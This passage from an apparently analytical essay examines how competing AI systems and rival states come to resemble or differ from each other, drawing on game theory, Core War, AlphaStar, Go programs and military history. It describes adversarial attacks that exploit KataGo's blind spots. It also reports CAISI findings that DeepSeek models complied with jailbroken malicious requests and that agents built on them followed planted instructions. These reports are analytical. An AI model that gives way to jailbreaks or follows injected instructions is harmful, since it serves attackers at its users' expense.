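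The defender in the earlier game had to hide its choice from the attacker, but both writers gain if one of them reveals hers. If she credibly announces that she will write only romances, the other does better with westerns, which bring him 2 instead of 1.5, and she gets 3. Each got only 1.8 when neither knew what the other would do.

Differences that come from competition for customers should therefore be unlike those that come from fear of attack. A company that specialises in coding wants everyone to know it, including its rivals, whereas an army has good reason to hide how its models differ from the enemy's. The company can also keep the same speciality for years, and it has to differ in ways that customers notice and value.

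## What repeated contests between programs produce

An army that finds a way to defeat its enemy's system may soon have to find another, because the enemy will change the system. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that species face the same problem and have to keep evolving just to hold their place, since their competitors, prey and parasites are evolving too. This became known as the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

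Researchers can rerun an arms race between computer programs to see whether it ends the same way, which nobody can do with a real one. In self-play, a program trains against itself or its own earlier versions. In co-evolution, several programs or groups of programs change in response to each other.

### Progress, cycles and convergence

An invented game with five strategies shows what such a contest can lead to. Rock, paper and scissors beat each other in the usual way, "master" beats all the others, and "novice" loses to all the others.

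Suppose a developer starts with a program that plays rock, and each new program has to beat only the one before it. The developer may build one that plays paper, then scissors, then rock again, and so on forever. Each program looks like an improvement because it beats its predecessor, but the developer is only repeating the same three programs.

Now suppose that each new program has to beat every earlier one. A developer who starts with rock can build paper next, but must then progress to master, the only program that beats both. Another developer who starts with scissors and then builds rock also needs master next. The two developers converge without having seen each other's work.

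All this depends on master being in the game. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, nothing beats both rock and paper, and a player's best option is a mixed strategy.

### Evolving programs in Core War

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) ran arms races of this kind in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Players write short programs, called warriors, that fight inside a simulated computer. The computer has a ring of 8,000 memory cells, each holding one instruction, and runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. It does not distinguish between code and data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions or its own. Some warriors scatter a fatal instruction through the memory, where the opponent may run it. Others copy themselves to many places, or search for the opponent before attacking.

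A battle lasts up to 80,000 steps and has as many points available as there are warriors. The points are divided evenly across the steps, and the warriors still alive at each step split that step's points equally. If two warriors fight and one dies halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the other gets 0.5.

GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI language model, wrote and modified the warriors, and the computer tested each new version in battle. To keep the search from narrowing too early, Kumar and colleagues sorted the warriors by how much memory they used and how many threads (parts of a program that run alongside each other) they started, then kept the best warrior of each type. Keeping only the best warrior overall gave worse results, especially in later rounds.

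The first experiment was a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people, which produced one specialist for each opponent. Of these warriors, 283 lost to or drew with at least one specialist. But a single specialist beat or matched only 27.9 per cent of them on average. A warrior that the language model wrote without any evolution beat 1.7 per cent.

In the main experiment, they started a separate arms race from each of 96 human warriors. Each round produced a new warrior, which joined the opponents for the next round. The new warrior had to do as well as possible in a shared battle against all its predecessors. This requirement is slightly weaker than having to beat each of them, because a warrior can score well in a shared battle and still lose to one of its opponents. In other versions, the new warrior faced only its latest predecessor or the latest few.

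Kumar and colleagues then tested the warriors in one-on-one matches against 317 human-written warriors that were not used in training, and compared the 96 arms races.

| What they measured | How | What happened over the rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Share of the human warriors that a warrior beat or matched | It rose |
| Behaviour | A warrior's list of scores against each human warrior | Different arms races produced more similar lists |
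| Code | A numerical encoding of the program's text | Different arms races produced code as varied as before |

The programs converged in behaviour but not in code. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the eyes of mammals and insects, which evolved separately but serve a similar function.

The convergence was weak. It did not appear in every arms race, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many of them. If the trend continued, complete convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds. The warriors also changed less from round to round as each arms race went on, but this is partly automatic, because one new opponent matters less when there are already many.

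The measure of behaviour also records only whom a warrior beats and by how much, so it resembles a capability profile more than a description of tactics. Two warriors that easily beat the same weak opponents will have similar scores, even if one scatters fatal instructions and the other copies itself. Kumar and colleagues show battles between evolved warriors that use different strategies. Their 96 arms races were not fully independent, because the same language model, given the same instructions, wrote all the warriors. Rival developers who all used the same coding assistant would be in a similar position.

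The search favoured some designs. Warriors with many threads usually did best, since an opponent has to stop every thread to kill them. Among those with few threads, the ones that spread through more of the memory did better. One evolved warrior beat about 80 per cent of the human-written warriors, but it is not typical, because Kumar and colleagues picked it as a good example.

They also counted cycles, in which three warriors beat each other as in rock, paper, scissors. Cycles were 77 per cent less common when new warriors faced all their predecessors than when they faced only the latest one. But generality rose in both cases, so facing a series of different opponents, even one at a time, seems to be enough to make programs more general. Facing the earlier opponents as well mainly kept programs from returning to old strategies.

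### Programs trained only to exploit others

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind developed AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources and build armies while seeing only part of what the opponent does. According to the paper *AlphaStar* (2019), the program was the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without any restrictions on the game. It ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially rated human players.

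Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain that ordinary self-play can get stuck in cycles in this game. They instead trained a league of twelve agents with different jobs:

- Three main agents tried to beat everyone in the league, including past versions of every agent. They played most often against the opponents that gave them the most trouble.
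- Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents and looked for their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

The exploiters did not have to be good all-round players. From time to time, they restarted from a model that imitated human players and looked for new tricks. This kept the league's strategies varied. Over 44 days, the league produced almost 900 different players, counting saved versions.

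In smaller tests, main agents trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540. Those trained with main exploiters reached 1,693, and those trained with both kinds of exploiter reached 1,824. On the usual rating scale, the 284-point gap between the lowest and highest ratings means the stronger agent would win about 84 per cent of games. Training with a varied set of exploiters therefore made the main agents stronger.

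Another test shows how a rating can hide a weakness. Agents trained by plain self-play were rated 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of agents that also practised against older versions. But the plain self-play agents won only 46 per cent of games against their own toughest past version, compared with about 70 per cent for the other group.

AlphaStar's main agents did not simply cycle through strategies. Late in training, the best mix of players from the league's whole history consisted mostly of recent ones. The main exploiters also did worse over time, which suggests that the main agents became harder to exploit.

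Human games were another source of variety, alongside exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues rewarded agents for following strategies taken from these games, and the rating fell to 149 when they used no human data at all. They trained only one full-sized league, so nobody knows whether a second one would have produced similar main agents. They tested AlphaStar under anonymous accounts so that opponents could not study it over many games, and they note that this did not measure how easily a persistent opponent could exploit it. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, later researchers gave exploiters specific goals, which made them much better at finding weaknesses.

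### Why variety may shrink near the top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that the number of competing strategies depends on skill. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies at that level beat each other in cycles. The top is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone. It is wide in the middle, where many styles each work against some opponents and fail against others.

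To measure the width, they find the equilibrium of the whole game and put the strategies it uses in the first group. They then remove these strategies and repeat the process with the rest until none are left. In the invented game with five strategies, the equilibrium is always to play master, so master forms a group of one. Rock, paper and scissors form the next group and novice forms the last, so the widths are 1, 3 and 1.

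Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that games like Go contain extremely long cycles. A group of strategies could each spend their first moves encoding an identification number with stones on their own half of the board. Each would then read the opponent's number, look up in a table which of them is supposed to win, and resign if it is supposed to lose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle. Half a Go board has room for about 1,000 bits, which allows a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. No serious player would use these strategies, but a learning program has no built-in reason to avoid them and could spend a long time switching among weak strategies.

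Researchers recommend training programs against a varied group of opponents. In experiments, a program that trained against a small group cycled between strategies. With a large enough group, training reached the best strategies in almost every game that people actually play. Strong programs may need fewer opponents, because fewer styles of play exist at their level.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested for the shape by generating about 1,000 players per game. They ran standard search programs at different strengths, including some set up to lose. All the games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four and Go on a tiny board, showed the shape of a spinning top. Records of human games suggest the same shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found that cycles were most common among middling players on the website Lichess and faded at high ratings. *JiangJun* (2023) found the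 same pattern in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

The Core War results, in which warriors became more alike as they became more general, fit the spinning-top shape, in which variety narrows among the strongest players. Some games, such as Blotto, have a different shape. Each Blotto player divides a fixed force between several battlefields without knowing how the opponent has divided theirs. A player who always uses the same division is easy to beat, and better play requires mixing more and more divisions, so variety keeps growing with skill. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that people enjoy games in which practice pays off and many styles are possible, which would explain why popular games have the spinning-top shape. People don't choose wars or markets for enjoyment, so there is less reason to expect the same shape there.

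### A weakness shared by many Go programs

In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The best programs learn by self-play and are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. They trained an adversary by playing it repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary had access to KataGo's move preferences in any position, but not to its parameters.

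Wang and colleagues' first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. It worked when KataGo did not look ahead, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. They then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Researchers trained another adversary against the corrected version of KataGo. This adversary leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until just before it loses the stones. The adversary won 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for KataGo to beat any human, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million.

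Human amateurs can easily beat this adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the claim that such cycles fade at high skill. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Czarnecki and colleagues did not test players trained to exploit one particular opponent. Their spinning top also becomes narrow near perfect play, and KataGo may be far from perfect even though it is much better than people.

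The attack also worked on programs that other developers had built, but mostly when people carried it out. The adversary trained on KataGo won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, because it still planned its moves as if it were playing KataGo. But one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, and he won over 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo player online. Other people have since used the trick against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a program by the Chinese company Tencent. The general idea transferred much better than the adversary's exact moves, so an attacker could discover such an idea on a public program and use it on a secret one.

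### Attempts to repair the Go programs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The old adversary soon lost nearly every game. But after more training, it won 47 per cent of games against the updated KataGo, using a variation of the same attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each. In the table, the defending program always examines 65,536 positions per move.

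| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| More training from positions with known attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

In each of the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. This produced an arms race in which both sides improved, with little cycling. When KataGo could look ahead even slightly, it usually beat all earlier adversaries, and new adversaries mostly beat all earlier versions of KataGo. At the end, KataGo still lost many games. To people, the successive attacks looked like small variations on one idea, all about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn almost every variation separately.

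It is unclear whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so defending against an attack that has already happened takes relatively little. But finding a new attack still takes much less computing power than building KataGo did. The adversary that won 42 per cent of its games needed 26 per cent of the computing power used for the program it played against. A separate adversary needed less than 5 per cent and won 81 per cent of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096.

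The test of a different network is the most relevant to rival developers. Most Go programs use a design that detects local patterns, which could explain why they misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues instead used a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, and trained it only on games against itself. The transformer had the same weakness. Even the original adversary, which was trained against KataGo, won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer.

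Tseng and colleagues think the most likely cause of the shared weakness is self-play. A program that meets only opponents that play the way it does may never see the positions that would reveal its mistake. If so, developers can give their systems the same weakness by sharing a training method, even if they use different network designs and never exchange data. But the researchers reached this explanation by ruling out the network design, and did not test it by training a Go program without self-play. They suggest trying methods that use a varied group of opponents, as AlphaStar's league did.

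### Two language models as rivals

If practising alone leaves a program with blind spots, a rival that fails on different problems might expose them. Beliaev (2026) tried this in *Agon* with language models solving mathematics problems. One model writes a solution. The other reads a summary of it, without the final answer, and then writes its own solution. The models swap roles at every training step.

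The second model gets 2 points for a correct answer, or 3 if the first model was wrong, and a small reward for correct formatting. Like the new firm that valued farmhouses, it gains more by being right where its rival fails. Beliaev tested the method on 300 difficult problems with a very small Qwen model.

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| One model by itself | 30% |
| One model by itself, which then revises its answer | 35% |
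| Two models, without the extra point | 46% |
| Two models, with the extra point | 61% |

These figures show better performance, but Beliaev did not measure whether the two models had different blind spots, which he calls a hypothesis. The rivals began as nearly identical copies of one model with small added components, so any useful difference had to develop during training. Reading each other's solutions could have made them more alike. Comparing their errors before and after training, for instance with CAPA, could show whether they grew more alike or more different.

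Beliaev also acknowledges that rivalry may not explain the gain from the extra point. Problems that the first model gets wrong are usually hard, so the extra point rewards success on hard problems, and the same bonus might work without a rival. He ran each version only once. Either model could write the first solution, and he reported whichever order scored better on the test problems.

### Specialists, generalists and the choice of opponent

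In these experiments, a program's opponents strongly influenced how it developed. Core War warriors evolved against one human opponent usually failed against others, and the Go adversary that beat KataGo lost to amateurs. Programs that faced a long series of opponents became more general, and in Core War they also began to behave more alike.

The value of a specialised counter depends on how often it will face the rival it targets. Suppose a specialist wins 95 per cent of contests against that rival and 28 per cent against anyone else, while a generalist wins 70 per cent against everyone. The specialist wins more often overall only if the targeted rival accounts for more than about 63 per cent of the contests. An army that expects to fight one particular enemy may meet this condition, but a consumer company with a dozen competitors probably won't.

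A specialised counter also depends on the rival's system staying the same. KataGo was easy to exploit because the attackers could train against a frozen copy, and a modest repair made the original adversary almost useless. A specialised counter is most valuable when the rival is slow to update its systems, or when the counter stays secret until it is used. If the rival adapts quickly, the developer must keep producing new counters or build a system that works against many opponents.

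Generalists converge only if the game has a small number of good all-round strategies. In a contest like Blotto, two excellent players may both be unpredictable and do completely different things in any one battle. Developers can also implement the same all-round strategy in different ways, as the warriors' code shows. Someone trying to break into a rival's system could then learn little from the code of their own, even if both systems beat the same opponents.

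### What does not carry over to states

States cannot fight each other thousands of times to see what works. Even China's training exercises are few compared with the games a program can play in a day, and the opponents in them are imitations. A state also can't bring back its enemy of 1950 to check that it could still win, whereas AlphaStar could replay any saved opponent. States may therefore be more likely to cycle through the same strategies, giving up an old defence because nobody has used the matching attack for decades.

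The contests between programs also gave exact scores and immediate results. A government may not know for years whether its AI would work in a war, and if deterrence succeeds, it may never find out. It can easily improve its systems to face the wrong opponent or to fight a war that doesn't happen.

All the games here except Beliaev's contest were purely competitive, whereas states often share an interest in avoiding war. A warrior in Core War cannot negotiate, refuse to fight or move the contest to a field where it is stronger.

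The 96 arms races in Core War never exchanged programs, so copying between them could not have made them more alike. But states watch one another's wars, buy one another's weapons and hire people who trained abroad. If two armies end up with similar AI, they may have found the same solution separately, or one may have imitated the other.

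## When states imitate and when they take another road

Theorists of international politics have long expected rival states to become alike. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, wrote in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that "competition produces a tendency toward the sameness of the competitors". No higher authority protects states, so each must provide for its own security. If one state finds a better way to fight, those that ignore it risk defeat. So states copy the most successful one, and their weapons and even their strategies grow similar. Waltz's main example was Prussia, which beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Other European powers and Japan then imitated its general staff, a permanent body of officers who plan wars in peacetime.

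Emulation means adopting the successful military practices or technology of a leading state. Resende-Santos (2007) built on Waltz's theory to explain why Argentina, Brazil and Chile created European-style mass armies around 1900. In a review quoted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), Andrew Kirkendall writes that these states copied a foreign army because they feared each other, and chose Prussia's because it had defeated France's, which they had admired until then. Chile started first, before its war with Bolivia and Peru had ended, because it expected to fight Argentina next. Argentina followed when it became rich enough, although many Argentines distrusted Germany for its ties to Chile.

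Chile and Argentina became more alike without copying each other, because both copied a third country that threatened neither of them. Rival AI developers could become more alike in the same way if they all copied one leading company.

Brazil is harder for Waltz to explain. It had the same neighbours and the same German example, but civilians distrusted the army, and its state governments were strong enough to block conscription. In *State building for future wars*, Taliaferro (2006) tries to explain such delays. A vulnerable state has reason to emulate the leading states, but it may also counter them by innovating. Its choice depends on how well it can draw money, people and materials from its society, which depends on its institutions, nationalism and ideology. In *Neoclassical realism and resource extraction*, Taliaferro (2012) also points to China and Japan, neighbours that responded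 very differently to Western imperialism in the nineteenth century.

Dall'Agnol (2022), in *From Offsetting to Emulation*, sets out four predictions from Taliaferro's work:

| | Serious external threat | Little external threat |
|---|---|---|
| Strong state | Copies what has worked elsewhere | Innovates |
| Weak state | Has difficulty copying | Carries on as before |

Dall'Agnol uses the framework to explain why Russia's military reforms of 1992, 1997 and 2003 changed little, while the 2008 reform succeeded. He argues that successful reform required a threat to the nuclear balance, a state strong enough to pay for it, and an obvious military failure. The first war in Chechnya was an obvious failure, but the state was too weak in the 1990s to act on it. Because only one of the four reforms succeeded, many other explanations would fit just as well.

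### A cloned computer and three offset strategies

In the late 1960s, the Soviet government had to decide whether to develop its own range of computers or clone IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. Soviet engineers had built some good machines, but many of their designs were incompatible with each other and had little software. All the computers in IBM's range could run the same programs, so a compatible clone would give Soviet users access to years of American software. Several leading Soviet designers objected, but the government chose the clone and produced it with its East European allies.

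The first clones went into production in the early 1970s. They were already a generation old, because IBM had introduced the System/370 in 1970. The Soviet bloc then cloned the System/370 too. Soviet and American computers became much more alike in design, but the Soviet ones remained less powerful. Cloning may not have caused the lag, since nobody knows whether the Soviets' own designs would have done better with the same money.

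The United States took another road in its military competition with the Soviet Union. An offset strategy uses better technology to make up for an unfavourable military balance. (Dall'Agnol and Resende-Santos use "offsetting" for something quite different, which is adding more troops, weapons and money.) Şahin (2026), in *Algorithmic Bipolarity*, lists three American offsets:

- The First Offset relied on nuclear weapons. In the 1950s they allowed the United States to deter the Soviet army without matching its size.
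- The Second Offset, from the 1970s, combined precision-guided weapons, better sensors and aircraft that are hard to detect by radar. American forces would find Soviet tanks far behind the front and destroy them with a small number of accurate weapons.
- The Third Offset, which the Pentagon announced in 2014, extends the idea to AI and autonomous systems.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington, considers the American technological advantage in the Cold War a great success. According to CNAS (2019), the Soviet Union never matched it, and it gave American forces a decisive lead over regional opponents for more than two decades after the Cold War.

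The offsets do not fit the predictions in the table, because the United States was a strong state under serious threat and still innovated. It may have had little choice, since it already led in technology and had nobody to copy. In Taliaferro's 2006 article, a threatened state can either emulate or innovate, but that makes the theory less useful for predicting which it will do.

Other states can also copy a successful offset. China now has its own stealth aircraft and precision missiles, and CNAS warns that China may match American technology, which the Soviet Union could not do. The difference an offset creates may therefore last only until rivals learn to build the same weapons.

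### What is hard to copy

How long imitation takes depends on the technology. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China has not Caught up yet*, argue that advanced weapons have become so complex that copying them is much harder than it was a century ago. They compare Germany's naval race with Britain before the First World War to China's attempts to imitate American stealth fighters. China had advantages that Germany lacked, including foreign investment, global trade and cyber espionage, so they reason that if copying were simple, China should have found it easy.

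Gady (2019) interviewed both researchers in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority*. They argue that stolen designs leave out much of what engineers know from experience, and that this knowledge is spread among many people. Small mistakes, such as a slight impurity in a turbine blade or a cooling hole of the wrong width, can destroy an engine. China had worked on jet engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, but its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. In a Washington Post article, Gilli and Gilli add that engineers on the F-117, an early stealth aircraft, estimated that the last 10 per cent of the work accounted for 40 per cent of the cost.

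The argument has weaknesses. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which a state can buy what it cannot make. It also notes that export controls and patents hinder copying. Governments would have less need of such laws if complexity were enough to stop it. China has since put its own engines into stealth fighters, so the difficulties only delayed it, an outcome Gilli and Gilli had thought possible. They also told Gady that fears about drones had largely faded, but three years later Russia and Ukraine began using cheap drones on a huge scale.

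AI models are much easier to copy than jet engines. Someone who steals an engine's drawings still has to build the engine, but someone who obtains a model's parameters has the working model. Many developers publish those parameters. The difficulties that Gilli and Gilli describe apply more to the chips that run the model, because making an advanced chip takes many precise steps and much practical experience. They also apply to a complete weapon that uses AI, which needs sensors, communications and software that work together. If Gilli and Gilli are right, rival states should converge faster in their models than in their chips and weapons.

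### How an early forecast has fared

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) considered how fast military AI would spread. He compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which have many uses, and described two possible futures. If companies led AI development and armies could use similar algorithms, AI would spread quickly and early adopters would gain little lasting advantage. If the most important military uses needed separate research, or if computing power became too expensive for most countries, the leaders would stay ahead.

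Parts of both forecasts have come true, and the use of AI has spread much more widely than the ability to develop it. Companies did lead the way, and the best open models, which any government can download, have recently been only months behind the best closed ones. But computing power also became extremely expensive, so few organisations can train a leading model from scratch. Horowitz treated fast diffusion and costly computing as leading to different futures, but both have happened together.

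He predicted less accurately what kind of AI armed forces would want. He expected systems built for one narrow task to matter most for the next two decades, but armed forces now use general-purpose language models as well. He cited DeepMind as a company that refused military work, but in February 2025 its owner, Google, dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. That July, the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

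Horowitz's main point was that how a military is organised matters more than who invents a technology. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a source of spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. It will be hard to tell which country has made the better choice about AI until there has been a major war, so this part of his argument remains untested for AI.

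### The same goals in different institutions

Şahin argues that competition in AI pushes the great powers towards similar aims. China and the United States both want to combine data from land, sea, air, space and computer networks, pass targets quickly from sensors to weapons, build autonomous systems, and help commanders decide faster. Waltz's theory would predict this. But Şahin thinks each country's institutions shape how it pursues these aims. In the American model, companies, universities and government agencies develop AI in a loose network, while in the Chinese model the party-state coordinates the work and links civilian and military research.

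Official documents support the first half of this argument. The Pentagon has a programme to connect all its forces' sensors and weapons in one network. According to its 2022 report on the Chinese military, the PLA has been discussing "multi-domain precision warfare" since 2021, which would use AI and a similar network to find weak points in American forces and strike them. The two networks would work in much the same way, but China's is meant specifically to defeat the American one.

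Similar aims do not prove that rivalry caused them. Any large army with many sensors needs help sorting the data, whether or not a rival is doing the same. Direct copying would be better evidence. MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, describes the PLA's strategy as "absorptive" in *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022). It says the PLA spends most of its technical effort on adopting and integrating inventions from elsewhere. That supports Waltz's account for China, but not for the United States, which has fewer Chinese inventions to absorb.

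Şahin's contrast between institutions is also too simple. No state plan created DeepSeek, which grew out of a private hedge fund, and in 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel.

Countries that share an aim may still prioritize different weapons. China's requests for systems that detect American ships and submarines reflect where it expects to fight. In 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, because China could build ships and missiles in large numbers. This was closer to imitation than the earlier offsets were, because the United States also sought an advantage in numbers.

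A state can copy a rival's weapon and also build weapons to defeat it. Gady asked Gilli and Gilli about Chinese anti-ship missiles, which cost about $1 million or less each, while an American aircraft carrier costs over $13 billion. Mauro Gilli agreed that weapons for defeating an expensive system are often much cheaper than the system. But he pointed out that China has built aircraft carriers too, so it either doubts its missiles or is wasting money. A third possibility is that China wants carriers to use against countries that have no such missiles.

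### Chips and software after export controls

The United States and China have moved furthest apart in hardware. The split began in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading American designer of such chips, responded with the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections to other chips. In October 2023, the United States restricted exports of the H800 as well.

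DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to the company's technical report, its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for managing communication, which made up for some of the lost speed. American developers with unrestricted chips had less reason to do this, but DeepSeek published its methods, so they could use whatever helped them. Scarcity can therefore lead one side to develop a technique that makes the two sides more alike if the other adopts it.

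Chinese companies have also developed their own chips, above all Huawei's Ascend series. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared a Huawei system of 384 chips with an Nvidia system of 72 chips in April 2025:

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 384 | 72 |
| Computing power, in petaflops | 300 | 180 |
| Electricity use compared with Nvidia's system | about 3.9 times | 1 |

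Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them, which takes about 2.3 times as much power for the same amount of computation.

A separate chip also needs separate software. Most developers write programs for Nvidia's platform, CUDA, and have to adapt them to run well on Huawei's platform, CANN. This is especially difficult for training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, met persistent technical problems and returned to Nvidia chips. It still planned to run the finished model on Huawei's.

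Other developers have trained large models on Chinese hardware. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had used about 6,000 Ascend chips to train a model with 718 billion parameters, which it said performed about as well as DeepSeek's R1. The model's design also resembled DeepSeek's. The performance comparison is Huawei's own, but it suggests that models can stay alike even when they are trained on different hardware.

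Separate hardware gives a country only limited protection from attacks on its models, because a model with the same parameters gives nearly the same answers on Huawei and Nvidia chips. An input that fools the model on one will usually fool it on the other. Separate chips do help against hidden faults in the hardware and against a rival cutting off the supply of chips.

### Open and closed release

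Chinese companies have published the parameters of many of their best models, partly for commercial reasons, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs secret. A company with few advanced chips cannot easily serve millions of foreign users, but it can let them run its model on their own computers. Open release may also reassure foreign customers who would not send their data to China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that keeping a model secret gives only a temporary advantage when technology changes quickly.

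The contrast between open Chinese models and closed American ones is far from complete. Alibaba kept its large Qwen3-Max model closed in 2025, and OpenAI released two open-weight models that August. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration encouraged American companies to release open models because these could become global standards and had "geostrategic value". The United States was promoting an approach that Chinese companies had already used to gain many users. But American companies had released open models years earlier, so the United States was not simply copying China.

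### Values required by governments

Governments also set political requirements for AI. Under China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, services for the public in mainland China must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that encourages people to overthrow the socialist system or divide the country. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms.

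A technical document from February 2024 explains how companies should check their models. They need one set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company cannot comply by making its model refuse all political questions.

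In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology it opposes. If the government ends a contract because the supplier broke its terms, the supplier has to pay the cost of shutting the system down.

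| | Chinese rules | American order |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Services for the public in mainland China | Language models bought by federal agencies |
| Political requirement | Uphold core socialist values | Be truthful and ideologically neutral |
| Main pressure on companies | Assessment, registration and legal penalties | Loss of government contracts |

The American order is much narrower. A company can still sell a model with other political leanings to anyone outside the federal government. But large companies may prefer to train one model for all their customers, so the order could affect private users too. The order also leaves officials to judge what counts as neutral, and people with different politics will disagree about that.

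### Political differences between models

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl and colleagues (2024) tested whether such differences show up in models. They asked nearly twenty models to describe about 4,000 political figures, then had each model rate how positively its own description portrayed the person. This let them compare the models' opinions without asking about politics directly.

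Buyl and colleagues found that the ratings differed between models from different regions, and that the same model's ratings differed when they asked in another language. American models also differed from each other on progressive values, so models from the same country do not necessarily share the same politics.

The method has some weaknesses. Each model rated its own writing, so two models could describe a person the same way but rate the description differently. A favourable description also isn't the same as political support. And Buyl and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from developers' deliberate choices and how much from the training texts.

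Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tested for censorship more directly by putting 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32 per cent, compared with less than 3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama. The Chinese models also refused more often in English, which suggests that censored Chinese texts in the training data were not the only cause.

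Developers can remove some of these differences without building a new model. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Perplexity reported that the model's reasoning ability was almost unchanged. Two systems can therefore give very different political answers and still share most of their parameters and many of their errors.

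### An American test of Chinese models

The American government has its own evaluations of Chinese models. The AI Action Plan asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to test them for agreement with the Communist Party's positions as well as for ability. CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with several American ones in September 2025. Its main findings were:

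- The best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model in software engineering and cybersecurity.
- With a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.
- Agents based on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their material.
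- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

These results suggest that rivals can have similar abilities but very different safeguards. A company that has to catch up quickly may spend less on protection against misuse. But the test covered only one Chinese company, and followers could copy better safeguards next.

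Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI had found no hidden code or data theft in its evaluation, yet presented weak safeguards as a national security threat. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer also sends no data to China. These are fair objections to some of the conclusions, but they do not explain the difference between 94 and 8 per cent.

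CAISI also has a conflict of interest. It belongs to a government that competes with China and wants other countries to buy American AI, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance. In its political test, CAISI checked models' answers for Chinese government narratives but not for misleading American ones. The test could therefore show that DeepSeek's models favoured Beijing more than American models did, but not whether American models favoured Washington.

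### Difference by choice and by necessity

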